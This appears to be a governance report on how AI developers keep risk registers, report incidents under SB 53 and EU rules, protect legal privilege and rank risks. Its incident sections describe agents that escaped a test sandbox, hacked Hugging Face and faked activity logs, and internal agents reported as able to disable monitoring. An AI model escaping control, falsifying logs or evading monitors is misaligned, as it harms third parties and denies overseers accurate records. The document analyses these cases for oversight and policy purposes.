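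OpenAI has cited the Accord as one reason for its agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. An audit of the company's controls as a whole would be broader than these specialised studies.

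### Why companies keep two frameworks

Before these laws, a developer's safety framework only stated its own policy. SB 53 made a published framework enforceable, and the largest developers responded by separating their voluntary promises from what they write for regulators.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework in California, where OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance. It is also the public summary of the fuller document that the EU Code requires. It says that OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because that document is meant to advance the science and reflect changing practice. The *Preparedness Framework* also does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

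Anthropic has done much the same. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice.

An attack that would probably kill 200 people exceeds the legal threshold of 50 deaths but falls well below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's voluntary framework. If staff record only whether a risk is "catastrophic", two teams using different definitions can give opposite answers and both be right. It is safer to record the estimated deaths and damage in the register, then check the figures against each definition.

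A dispute in early 2026 shows why a company might want this separation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* three months later. Prosecutors would now probably start with that document, but the boundary is not entirely clear because OpenAI still refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of its deployment governance. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

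Lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording, because under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking a firm promise in its legal framework. In its framework's chapter on outside experts, for example, OpenAI says that it "may" solicit their input. SaferAI, however, gave higher scores to firm promises. A company can promise more in a second, voluntary document, but it can also drop those promises more easily.

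### An agent under test breaks into another company

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from its test environment, enters another company's servers and reads personal data about customers in California, New York, Illinois and France. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars. The table shows the main rules that could apply. The securities rules apply to listed companies, and the two data protection laws mainly put duties on the company that held the data.

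| Regime | Does the event qualify? | Who must be told | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably the same answer as in California | State authorities | 72 hours |
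| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Probably the same answer as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the model is covered | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 5 days from learning that the model was involved |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the people |
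| California data breach law | Yes, if the agent acquired certain unencrypted data, such as social security numbers | Affected residents | 30 days |
| US securities rules | Yes, if a listed company's systems were breached and it judges the incident material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days from that judgement |
| White House Accord | It does not define an incident | The board committee receives general reports | None |

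SB 53 is the hardest to apply. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the example involves none of these. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The remaining kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

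This question came up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The exclusion in California's AI law covers only deception, and only when the test was designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which could support an argument that the event was reportable. But at a hearing on August 10, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

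Under the EU Code, whether a developer must report an escape depends more on whether the model has been released. The AI Act does not cover research and testing of models before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that an escape by an unreleased model is outside its duties. The argument is weaker if the escape also involves a released model. The Code also covers risks across a model's whole life, which favours reporting in doubtful cases.

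To apply these definitions, a lawyer needs facts from both safety and security staff. Safety staff know what the evaluation was supposed to elicit, which models took part, and whether the agent's behaviour is likely to recur in a more dangerous form. Security staff know when the first alert came, how the agent got out, which systems and data it reached, and whether it still has access. Deciding whether the agent was deceptive requires both teams. Security staff can establish that it changed a log entry, but they would probably need safety staff to judge whether it did so to avoid detection or by accident.

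The companies must also decide when the time limit starts. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours from when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas Fisher Phillips count from when it determines that one has. Suppose that security staff see an intrusion on March 1, safety staff identify the company's own model as the cause on March 3, and lawyers conclude on March 10 that the event qualifies. New York's deadline is March 6 if the March 3 findings support a reasonable belief, or March 13 if the time runs from the lawyers' conclusion. The EU deadline is March 8, five days after the company learned of its model's involvement, so lawyers who first hear about the event on March 9 have already missed it.

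The company that was broken into has the clearest duties to notify, but it may not know who the intruder was or what happened to the data. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. OpenAI's logs might be the best evidence of what an agent copied. Hugging Face's lawyers would want them quickly, but OpenAI's lawyers would have reasons to be careful about what they hand over.

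OpenAI has called for California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A company designing a register now should probably record escapes and near misses even where no current law requires a report.

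### Why written findings worry lawyers

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The work product doctrine protects documents that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an agent broke into a server, the company cannot hide the break-in by describing it in a letter to a lawyer.

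A risk register would rarely qualify for either protection. Staff maintain it to run the business and would do so even if nobody ever sued. Copying a lawyer on it changes little, and sharing it widely makes it harder to argue that it is a confidential request for legal advice.

The invented register entry in the first section puts the yearly chance of a break-in at 25% and the harm at $40 million, with a $600,000 fix due in three weeks. This precision makes the entry useful to an engineer, but also to a lawyer for the victims if the agent escapes in the second week. The lawyer could use it to show that the company knew about the danger, estimated the harm in dollars, and kept running the tests while a cheap fix was pending.

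This worry became more concrete on November 16, 2026, when California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He relied on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so an event that fell below SB 53's reporting threshold still led to a case. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that figure is now in the complaint. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the Attorney General also alleges the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

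A company that never counted its incidents would have no figure to disclose, so a cautious lawyer might understandably ask for fewer, shorter and less widely shared documents. Keeping no records at all is also legally risky, because it can look negligent and regulators increasingly demand documentation.

### The Capital One ruling

Putting a lawyer in charge doesn't always solve the problem. In 2019 an intruder took data on roughly 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside law firm signed another agreement under which Mandiant would do essentially the same work at the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them.

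Customers who sued Capital One asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The court ruled this way because it concluded that Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even with no prospect of litigation. The description of the work had barely changed, the bank had originally treated Mandiant's retainer as a business expense, and about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm had received the report.

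Sending the findings to 50 employees helped the customers argue in court that the bank had wanted the report for business reasons. This is awkward for anyone who wants a common register, because such wide distribution sounds like good practice to a risk manager, since some of those employees presumably had to fix things.

### What lawyers do to protect privilege

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) examined how concerns about legal privilege affect the response to cyberattacks. They conducted more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others in the field.

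One study found that lawyers often direct the technical investigation and restrict it to preserve confidentiality. They limit direct communication between the investigators and the client, and tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. They sometimes insist on a firm that does not know the client's systems, because a firm with an existing contract looks more like an ordinary business supplier. They also restrict which employees can see the conclusions and often refuse to give written findings to insurers and regulators. The study found that lawyers increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report.

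The people who would have to fix the systems may therefore never get a full written account of what went wrong. A risk register depends on such an account. If the investigators cannot make recommendations, someone else has to work out the response, perhaps without access to the evidence.

The study's interviews can show that a practice exists and how people explain it, but they are a weak basis for estimating how common it is. The researchers also did not measure whether companies with more restrictive lawyers later suffered more breaches. They studied ordinary cyberattacks, so applying their findings to AI developers requires some extrapolation, though less when the AI incident is itself a cyberattack.

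The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had some similar restrictions. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI may have had reasons unrelated to litigation, and it allowed them to publish a report. Still, readers learned much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's response.

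### Candour and separate reports

Defenders of privilege reply that it encourages candour. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court extended the privilege to employees' communications with a company's lawyers, reasoning that lawyers need full and frank information to give sound advice. An engineer who ignored an alert may be more willing to admit it in a protected interview than in a document that might be read out in court, so without privilege the company might learn less about what happened.

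This argument seems right about interviews but much weaker as a reason to withhold the results from engineers. A company can protect an engineer's account of why she ignored the alert and still tell the infrastructure team that the alert needs a different threshold. The account is useful for legal advice, but the company should fix the threshold regardless of any lawsuit.

Some companies run two investigations and produce two reports, one for ordinary business purposes and one for their lawyers. After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target had one team from the telecommunications company Verizon carry out the business investigation while a separate Verizon team helped Target's lawyers. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation. However, the two investigations have to be separate in practice. The law firm Clark Hill claimed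 a similar arrangement after a cyberattack, but in 2021 a federal court in Washington found little sign that the supposed business investigation had produced findings, and ordered the firm to disclose the report prepared for its lawyers.

An AI developer could do the same after an escape. The factual report would contain the timeline, the weakness the agent exploited, the systems it reached and the repairs, each with an owner and a deadline. Staff would enter this information in the register and should assume that a court may read it. The legal memorandum would cover possible liability, the strength of the company's defences and any unsettled questions about reporting. The lawyers would keep it, and the register would record only that legal advice exists and whom to ask.

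This costs more, since two groups have to do some of the same work. It also leaves a gap in the register, because the company needs the lawyers' estimate of what a lawsuit might cost to rank the risk by expected loss, but that estimate is among the most sensitive numbers in the memorandum. A broad range, such as "$10 million to $100 million", reveals less than a precise forecast, but even a range might not stay private.

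In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court held that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. It is uncertain whether the same rule will apply to investigations under the AI Act. At a company with European operations, a General Counsel who relies on American rules could wrongly assume that these communications are protected.

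### Secrets that are dangerous in themselves

An AI company would have reasons to restrict access to its risk register even if no one could sue it. An entry on the security of model weights might identify where the company stores a model, who can approve access and which control has failed, all of which would help a thief. Entries on biological risks can also be dangerous, for instance if an evaluator records the step at which a model solved a problem that usually stops amateurs from making a pathogen. Most of the people ranking the risk do not need that detail.

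SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on the internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

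The law bars most employees from seeing some evidence. OpenAI notes that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. A risk officer without a security clearance might have to accept a colleague's score for a nuclear risk without seeing the basis for it.

A company may also have to keep sensitive documents from its own AI agents, which can search internal files much faster than an employee can. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the Attorney General's statement that OpenAI had found that agents it deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A list of the monitoring system's known weaknesses would be useful to such an agent, so a company should restrict access for its software as well as its staff.

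A company can still keep a common list by splitting each entry. Staff in all three functions might see a short title, the score, the owner, the deadline and the status, while the exploit, the biological details and the legal advice stay in restricted files. Someone has to write the titles carefully, because a title such as "outbound traffic unblocked on evaluation server 12" gives away most of the secret. At least a few people, drawn from all three functions, need access to nearly all of the restricted files, or nobody can check whether the scores are comparable.

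## How separate registers are combined and ranked

Staff who can open every restricted file still need a method for ranking entries from three functions together. The most detailed public guidance is NIST's IR 8286 series, five reports on how to combine an organisation's cybersecurity registers and feed the results into enterprise risk management. NIST wrote the steps for cybersecurity, but an AI developer could also apply them to safety and legal risks. The series is guidance and does not establish whether organisations that integrate their risk work do better.

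### From working registers to a short list for leaders

The process starts with the registers that individual teams keep for their own work, where each entry is already a summary. Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping the assumptions, the full scenario and the names of the people involved in a separate risk detail record. Someone who reads only the register can't tell whether "likelihood: 25%" came from 200 test runs or from a guess in a meeting.

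The teams then need common scales, because a "high" exposure in one business unit may be only "moderate" in another under the same conditions. Leaders can avoid much of this problem by issuing one template in advance, with fixed definitions and a single time frame for likelihood. Otherwise, a risk officer has to convert the registers to a common format. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual techniques: renaming columns, converting "high, medium, low" to "1, 2, 3", multiplying likelihood by impact to fill a single exposure column, or dropping columns that seem irrelevant at the higher level.

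Most of these conversions lose information. Once the officer has multiplied likelihood by impact, a 50% chance of losing $2 million looks the same as a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion, since both come to $1 million a year. The safety team may also record the number of people at risk, which the officer drops because the company's list has no column for it. Missing values are a less obvious danger. The report's suggestions for filling a column that a lower register lacks include "N/A" and "0". If the legal team never estimated likelihoods and the officer enters zeros, every legal risk has zero exposure and falls to the bottom of the list. Entering "N/A" is much safer because it prompts someone to ask about the missing estimate.

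Staff also copy all the entries into one place, usually before they convert them. They tag each entry with its source so that anyone can trace it back. Entry 1 from system A, for example, becomes A-1. They leave out risks that are too rare or too small to matter at the higher level, and they merge duplicates. If an entry describes a weakness or an audit finding rather than a risk, they discuss it with the register's owner. In one of the report's examples, three units record the possible theft of business documents, patient health records and employees' financial information. Their manager replaces these with a single entry about an outsider who uses malicious code to steal documents. The report warns that the entry must still specify the type of information, because likelihood and impact may differ by type.

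Merging the scores is harder. One option in the report is a three-point estimate, which uses the lowest value as the best case, the highest as the worst case and the mean of the others as the most likely. Suppose four teams put the yearly chance of a similar theft at 5%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The merged entry then has a most likely value of 11% and does not show which team estimated 40%. The 11% is also the wrong figure for the company as a whole. If the four thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 55%, which is higher than any team's estimate. Quinn and colleagues do caution that an enterprise's combined risk is not necessarily the sum of the entries in its registers.

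The merged cybersecurity list then joins the lists from other disciplines in the enterprise register. Officers score each risk in this register by its effect on the organisation's finances, reputation and mission, and a risk that threatens several objectives may rank above one that threatens a single objective. Quinn and colleagues note that the financial score at this level is often just "high", "moderate" or "low", so a team may spend weeks on a dollar estimate that executives see only as "moderate". Senior officials may also add their own judgement of likelihood and impact. The guidance describes this as an opportunity for them to talk to the original risk managers, who might otherwise never learn why their score changed.

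Officers select the most important risks from the enterprise register for a short enterprise risk profile, such as a top ten. Leaders who read only the profile do not see risks below the cut-off. Thirty teams might each report a $0.5 million exposure to the same faulty server, and none of the entries would make the profile, although together they total $15 million. A careful officer would have merged these entries before selecting the top risks. Finding such patterns is one of the main benefits of combining registers, because no single team can see them.

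Finally, leaders send decisions back down to the teams. They can change budgets, priorities or the amount of risk they will accept, pay centrally for a measure that several teams had each been funding, or choose between responses when one team has accepted a risk that another has mitigated. The main problems at this step are lost detail and delay. An evaluation engineer who hears that the company has a "low appetite" for containment failures still has to work out when to stop a run. If the registers are updated quarterly, the decision may also rest on three-month-old information.

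Quinn and colleagues keep emergencies out of this process and assign them to incident response. They also say managers should have full access to the original entries, so that the summaries do not prevent anyone from reviewing a particular decision.

### Grids and expected annual loss

Most ranking methods are variations on two basic methods. The first uses a likelihood-by-impact grid, also called a risk matrix. Staff choose a likelihood band and an impact band, then read the rating from the cell where the two bands meet. The bands and ratings in this grid are invented.

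| Chance per year | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1–20 million | Loss over $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10–50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

A grid is quick to use and doesn't require people to agree on precise numbers. Quinn and colleagues consider descriptive ratings helpful for a first assessment and for intangible harms, but prefer numerical methods where the context allows.

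The second method uses expected annual loss, which is a risk's yearly likelihood multiplied by its impact. The register template lists this figure as "exposure". Its advantage is that managers can compare it directly with the cost of a fix. For example, a measure that costs $600,000 a year and reduces expected annual loss by $9 million is worth buying.

Expected loss does not show how the losses are spread, however. A 50% chance of losing $2 million each year and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, but a company with $500 million in the bank could survive the first for a long time, while the second could bankrupt it. The NIST reports use the term risk capacity for the most risk an organisation can endure. They also show a loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. In their example, an invented organisation has about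 a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more. A company that does not want to draw such curves could at least record a bad-case loss next to each expected loss.

### How grids misrank risks

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of risk matrices, which had become popular even though little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Cox considers a ranking correct if it orders risks by probability multiplied by loss, so his results matter only to someone who accepts that standard.

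A grid can therefore put two risks in the wrong order. The invented grid rates a 60% chance of losing $2 million as "high" and a 9% chance of losing $400 million as only "medium". The expected losses are $1.2 million and $36 million, so the lower-rated risk has an expected loss 30 times as large. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this problem risk inversion and repeats an example from Cox that involves fuel leaks and a US military standard.

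Grids also put very different risks in the same category. A 1% chance of losing $30 million is "medium" too, although its expected loss is 120 times smaller than that of the $400 million risk. According to Cox, a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly selected pairs of risks. A two-by-two grid with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5 shows why the figure is so low. Only comparisons between the cell where both values are high and the cell where both are low are always right. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, two random risks fall one in each of those cells one time in eight. For any other pair, the ratings are either equal or possibly wrong.

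The most serious result is that a grid can rank smaller risks above larger ones when likelihood falls as impact rises. Suppose that on the same two-by-two grid, likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.4 and 0.35 is "low" because both numbers are under 0.5, and its product is 0.14. A risk with 0.65 and 0.1 is "medium" because one number is over 0.5, but its product is only 0.065. Every "medium" risk on this line is smaller than every "low" one, so a manager who followed the grid would do worse than one who flipped a coin. Cox calls such grids "worse than useless". An AI developer's register probably has some of this pattern, with many frequent minor misuses and a few rare catastrophes, though real risks would not fit the line exactly.

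Cox also set out conditions that a sensible grid should meet. *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a blog post about his theorem, summarises them:

- Every risk in the top category (red) is quantitatively larger than every risk in the bottom category (green).
- As far as possible, risks of equal size have the same colour.
- A small change in likelihood or impact does not move a risk straight from red to green, or back.

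Under the first condition alone, no cell in the lowest likelihood band can be red if that band starts at zero. The band then includes events so improbable that their expected loss is smaller than that of some green risk, however bad the outcome. The designer has to break the condition, keep rare catastrophes out of the top category, or divide the lowest band more finely.

These mathematical results show what can happen, but they don't establish how often real companies misrank their risks, and the 10% figure depends on drawing risks at random. A grid becomes much more reliable if each band covers a factor of ten (0.1–1%, 1–10% and so on) and staff add the two band numbers to get a score. A risk that scores at least two points more is then always larger, and one that scores a single point more can be smaller by at most a factor of ten. That might be accurate enough to choose which of 200 entries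 deserve a proper estimate, but not to decide whether a $500,000 fix is worthwhile.

Better arithmetic does not help if people disagree about the inputs. Cox points out that rating the severity of an uncertain outcome requires interpretation, and two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks. A lawyer may rate an AI agent's escape by the most likely settlement, while a safety researcher rates it by the worst thing the agent could have done.

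### The shared credential

Expected loss can also give the wrong answer if each function counts only its own losses. Suppose that several automated jobs at an AI company share one credential that gives access to internal systems. The figures here are invented. Each year there is a 30% chance that someone abuses the credential, and cleaning up costs $1 million. With probability *q*, the abuse leads to an AI agent breaking out of its test environment, which costs $60 million more. After a breakout, there is a 40% chance that the company notifies a regulator late, which costs another $20 million. The security team could halve the chance of abuse by giving each job its own credential, at a cost of $0.5 million a year.

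The fix prevents 0.15 cases of abuse a year. The security team counts only its own loss, so it sees a saving of $0.15 million and declines to spend $0.5 million on the fix. That decision is reasonable given the figures on its register.

For the company as a whole, the expected cost of one case of abuse, in millions of dollars, is:

1 + *q* × (60 + 0.4 × 20) = 1 + 68*q*

The fix therefore saves 0.15 × (1 + 68*q*) million dollars a year. The table divides the saving among the three functions, in millions of dollars.

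| *q* | Security | Safety | Legal | Total saving | After paying for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.024 | 0.354 | −0.146 |
| About 0.034 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.048 | 0.558 | +0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4.50 | 0.60 | 5.25 | +4.75 |

If half of all abuses lead to a breakout, the joint view reverses the security team's decision by a wide margin. The safety team would save $4.5 million and could pay for the fix on its own, provided it knew that the credential was the cause. At *q* = 0.04, the fix is still worth buying, but none of the three functions would save enough to pay for it alone, so someone with a budget for the whole company would have to buy it.

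At *q* = 0.02, however, the security team was right to decline the fix, even after counting everyone's losses. The fix is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 3.4%, and nobody at this company has measured *q*. In a meeting, 2% and 50% might both sound plausible, so a manager could choose a high number to justify the fix or a low one to save money. This calculation may therefore be no more reliable than the security team's original one, although it looks more rigorous.

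The break-even point is still useful because people can often agree that a number is well above 3.4% without agreeing on what it is. It can also be used to work out how much testing would settle the question. Staff could give agents a stolen credential in a staged environment and count the breakouts. If there were none in 50 independent trials, *q* could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence), so the fix might still be worth buying. It would take 86 trials without a breakout to put *q* below the break-even point, and the result would apply only if agents behaved the same way in the staged environment as in the real one.

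The other figures are guesses as well. If a breakout costs $30 million instead of $60 million, the break-even point rises to about 6%.

### Recording how risks are linked

A company might hope to avoid the security team's mistake by pasting all three risks into one list. With *q* at 0.5, and assuming that the credential is the only way an agent can break out, the list would look like this:

| Entry | Function | Chance per year | Own loss | Expected annual loss |
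|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks out | Safety | 15% | $60 million | $9 million |
| Late notice to regulator | Legal | 6% | $20 million | $1.2 million |
| Abuse of shared credential | Security | 30% | $1 million | $0.3 million |

The entries use common scales and the arithmetic is correct, but the entry with the cheap fix ranks last. A manager who started from the top would look for ways to prevent breakouts, perhaps a more secure test environment, and might never notice that spending $0.5 million would remove half of the $10.5 million total. Sorting the entries by category would not help either, because it groups similar risks, such as two kinds of credential theft, and these three have little in common except that one can cause the next.

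The list needs to include the links. Quinn and colleagues warn that leaving out secondary losses understates a risk and leads to the wrong response. They would also enter each combination of events separately. If a website and a customer help desk could each fail, for instance, the register may need a third entry for both failing at once. For the credential, the combinations would be:

- abuse alone (15% a year, $1 million)
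- abuse and a breakout (9%, $61 million)
- abuse, a breakout and late notice (6%, $81 million)

These entries also add up to $10.5 million, and each now includes the credential. But the number of combinations grows quickly as chains branch. If the safety team also keeps its own entry for breakouts, the company counts the same loss twice.

It may be easier to keep one entry per event, with only that event's own loss, and add fields for its possible causes and consequences, the likelihood of each step, and how staff estimated that likelihood. The credential entry might then read "leads to agent breakout; probability 0.02 to 0.5; no tests yet". A spreadsheet can use these fields to calculate the total effect of a fix, and a reader can see which estimate is weakest. NIST's basic template has no separate column for links between events, but it allows organisations to add fields. *Problems with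 Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* mentions a more elaborate tool, RISKEE, which its developers are basing on attack trees, diagrams of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal.

No single function could fill in these fields for the credential. Security staff know which systems it opens, safety staff have some idea of whether an agent would use it to escape, and lawyers know when the reporting deadline would start. The central risk officer probably has to bring all three together to discuss the same event and what would happen next. Even a company with three separate registers could hold that discussion for its 20 most serious entries, and might gain more from doing so than from merging the registers without recording any links between entries.

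### Fines and mass casualties

The risks that AI developers worry about most do not have a price in dollars, unlike everything in the credential example. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that dissimilar risks are hard to compare and say that organisations often translate them into financial impact, including the cost of damage to their reputation and mission. This works tolerably well for staff shortages and server failures, but badly for an attack that kills thousands of people, because a company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm.

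A company could put a price on deaths instead of on its own liability. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses a model to kill 10,000 people, and the company values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A 40% chance of a $20 million fine comes to $8 million, so the two risks would rank close together. But nobody can distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 with much confidence, and those odds would make the expected loss $100 million or $1 million. Many people would also object to the comparison, because they reject the price or think 10,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over 10,000 years.

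Alternatively, the company can use two tiers, ranking possible catastrophes by expected deaths on one list and everything else by dollars on another, and leaders can give each list its own budget. The legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage could divide the two. Staff then don't have to put a dollar value on lives every time they update the register. Leaders still weigh lives against money when they set the two budgets, but they do so openly and only once or twice a year. The catastrophe list also needs a minimum probability, or a one-in-a-billion scenario would take precedence over a near-certain $50 million loss. The register also has to link related risks across the two lists, because a $1 million credential problem can be the first step towards a catastrophe.

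Another option is to record ranges and rank two risks only when their ranges do not overlap. If one risk has an expected loss of $1–4 million a year, another $2–30 million and a third $0.1–0.5 million, the third is the smallest, but the order of the other two is unknown. The company could then pay to narrow the $2–30 million estimate before paying for any fix. However, estimates for the most serious AI risks may be so wide that they overlap with nearly all the others.

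Of the options, structured group judgement has the best experimental support. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, published in 2001 by Florig, Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one such method. In this method, experts define the risks and summarise each one on a sheet using the same attributes, such as the expected number of deaths and how well scientists understand the risk. Participants then use the sheets to rank the risks, individually and in groups. The researchers tested the method on an invented middle school whose pupils faced 22 health and safety risks.

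In the main test, 218 risk managers ranked the school's risks directly. They also said how much each attribute mattered to them, and the researchers used their answers to calculate a second ranking. The two rankings were reasonably consistent, for individuals and for groups. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Participants were largely satisfied with the process. Consistency and agreement were both lower for one set of risks, which the researchers called high-variance.

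An AI developer could copy this quite easily. Its summary sheets might cover expected deaths, the worst plausible outcome, the cost to the company, who would be harmed, whether the harm is reversible and how good the evidence is. People from all three functions would rank the risks individually before meeting, which should give some protection against groupthink, one of the biases that Quinn and colleagues warn about. The group would need to agree on which risk should come first, but not on a monetary value for a life.

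The experiments measured consistency and agreement, though, and a group can agree on a wrong ranking. School accidents and common illnesses are also much better understood than agent breakouts or AI-assisted pandemics. If the experts who write an AI company's summary sheets misjudge a probability by a factor of 100, everyone in the group will probably make the same mistake.

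## What statistical studies show about integrated risk management

Researchers in finance and insurance have compared companies that practise enterprise risk management (ERM) with companies that manage each kind of risk separately, to see whether ERM companies are worth more, have lower costs or get steadier results. Most of the data come from insurers, which price risk as part of their business and adopted ERM early. None of these studies covers AI developers or isolates the effect of a common risk register.

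### A 20% premium for US insurers

The best-known result comes from a 2011 study of 117 listed US insurers between 1998 and 2005, which Hoyt and Liebenberg (2015) summarise in *Evidence of the Value of Enterprise Risk Management*. Because companies rarely publish their risk procedures, they searched regulatory filings, annual reports and news for signs of enterprise risk management (ERM). They found 23 adopters and counted each as practising ERM from the first year in which they found a sign of it.

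The study measured a company's value by Tobin's Q, a ratio that compares what investors think a company is worth with what its assets would cost to replace. It calculated Q as the market value of the shares plus the book value of the liabilities, divided by the book value of the assets. The median was 1.036. An earlier version, *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2010), found that insurers with enterprise risk management (ERM) had a Q roughly 20% higher than other insurers after adjustment for differences such as size and profitability. A still earlier version, covering 125 insurers from 2000 to 2005, found a difference of about 17%, according to the literature review *Determinants and Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Gatzert and Martin, 2015).

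A 20% premium is surprisingly large. The median insurer's liabilities were about three times the market value of its shares. Since the formula takes liabilities at book value, a 20% higher Q would mean that the shares were worth about 80% more. A risk programme alone seems unlikely to have done this, so part of the premium probably reflects other things the adopters had in common.

Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by estimating two equations together, one for the decision to adopt ERM and one for the company's value. The method works best if some factors influence adoption but have no other connection with value, so factors such as institutional ownership and the use of reinsurance appear only in the adoption equation. But pension funds and other institutions may prefer to own well-run companies, which would make the correction incomplete. The data are also thin, since only about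 60 of the 687 yearly observations come from insurers with ERM.

### From good controls to full integration

Hoyt and Liebenberg could only sort insurers into those with ERM and those without. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2010), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Increase Firm Value?*, used a finer measure, the five-level grades that the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had begun to give insurers' risk management. They took the April 2008 grades for 82 listed insurers and compared the Q of insurers at each level with that of insurers at level 3, after allowing for size, debt, profitability and other differences.

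| S&P grade | What it means | Insurers | Q compared with level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak | No reliable way to control losses from at least one major risk | 6 | −0.138 |
| 2. Adequate | Reliable controls, but perhaps a separate system for each kind of risk | 45 | −0.094 |
| 3. Adequate, positive trend | Strong controls, but no well-developed process for coordinated decisions | 12 | 0 |
| 4. Strong | Coordinated management of risks, with attention to emerging ones | 14 | 0.000 |
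| 5. Excellent | As level 4, but further advanced | 5 | −0.057 |

The differences for levels 1 and 2 are statistically significant, but those for levels 4 and 5 are not. McShane and colleagues treat the first three levels as progressively better traditional risk management and the last two as enterprise risk management. On that reading, insurers gained value by making their separate controls reliable, but gained nothing more by integrating them.

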